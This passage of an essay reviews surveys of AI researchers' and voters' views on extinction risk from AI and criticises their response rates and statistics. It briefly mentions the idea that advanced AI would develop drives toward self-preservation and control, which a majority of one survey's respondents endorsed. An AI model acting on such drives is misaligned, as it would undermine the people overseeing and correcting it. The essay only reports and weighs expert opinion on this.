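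Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. This is a serious limitation because researchers who gave the same answer may have had different dangers in mind, like the people who signed the statement on extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the answers are rough guesses. She thinks they are still worth having because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

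Worried researchers might also have been keener to reply, but Grace has a good answer to this. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. The figures can be very different when people do select themselves. The audience for a public event on the subject at Harvard answered nearly the same question beforehand, and its median fell between 40 and 60 per cent.

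A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and drew a calmer conclusion. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". According to Tech Brew (2025), the team complained that a few powerful people were drowning out the range of views among researchers. AI Impacts, which is defending its own rival survey, objects that only 4 per cent of the people the team approached replied. A rate that low does leave more room for bias. The surveys may also conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation.

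AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in late 2025, so its published figures are from long before the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers seem to have become more cautious since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Some may have been worried about hacking or jobs, so the result does not show how many expected a catastrophe.

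In the 2024 comparison by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts were more likely than voters to want AI to continue at its current pace or go faster. Voters thought the 18 dangers were both more likely and more harmful than experts did, and they also thought threats to humanity's existence were more likely. Both groups, however, thought these existential threats were much less likely than economic or ethical dangers, and much worse if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks.

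The researchers said it was "indeterminate" which group was mistaken. Experts know the technology better, but they may play down dangers that their own work creates. Voters lack that motive, but vivid subjects such as terrorism may affect them more. The sample of experts is also weak, because only 120 of the 8,000 people the team wrote to replied, or 1.5 per cent.

### What AI researchers know

An AI researcher can build excellent systems without having read the argument that people could lose control of them. Field asked experts how well they knew certain technical terms. Of the 1,090 people he contacted, 111 replied, about two thirds of them academics. Every respondent knew something about machine-learning algorithms, but many knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence.

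The abstract of Field's paper states that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that this is mistaken. Respondents could answer that they had never heard of it, had heard of it, knew a little, knew a fair amount or knew it well. The 21 per cent are those who chose one of the last two answers. Another 63 per cent chose one of the first two, which leaves 16 per cent who knew a little. More than 37 per cent had therefore heard of the term, because the 63 per cent includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

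People can also hold the idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some may have worked this out for themselves, and others may have picked it up from films.

The experts who knew least about the term tended to be the least concerned. Among those familiar with it, 29 per cent thought that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, and blames "cartoonish" public versions of the argument for hiding the serious one. That may be true of some sceptics, but the correlation between knowing the term and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23. Squared, that means familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

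Even a strong correlation would not show who was right. Reading the argument may persuade people, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read it. About one in ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because they chose to work on the problem. People who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that is not evidence for astrology. A sceptic could also apply Field's reasoning to the most concerned experts, who he found knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The AI Impacts result also fits his explanation poorly, since researchers who had barely considered the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else.

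Field tried a more direct test by giving each person one of four texts at random and then asking for their opinions again. The texts were a passage by Russell on alignment, Joy's 2000 essay, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a Wired article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents liked Russell's passage best. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.
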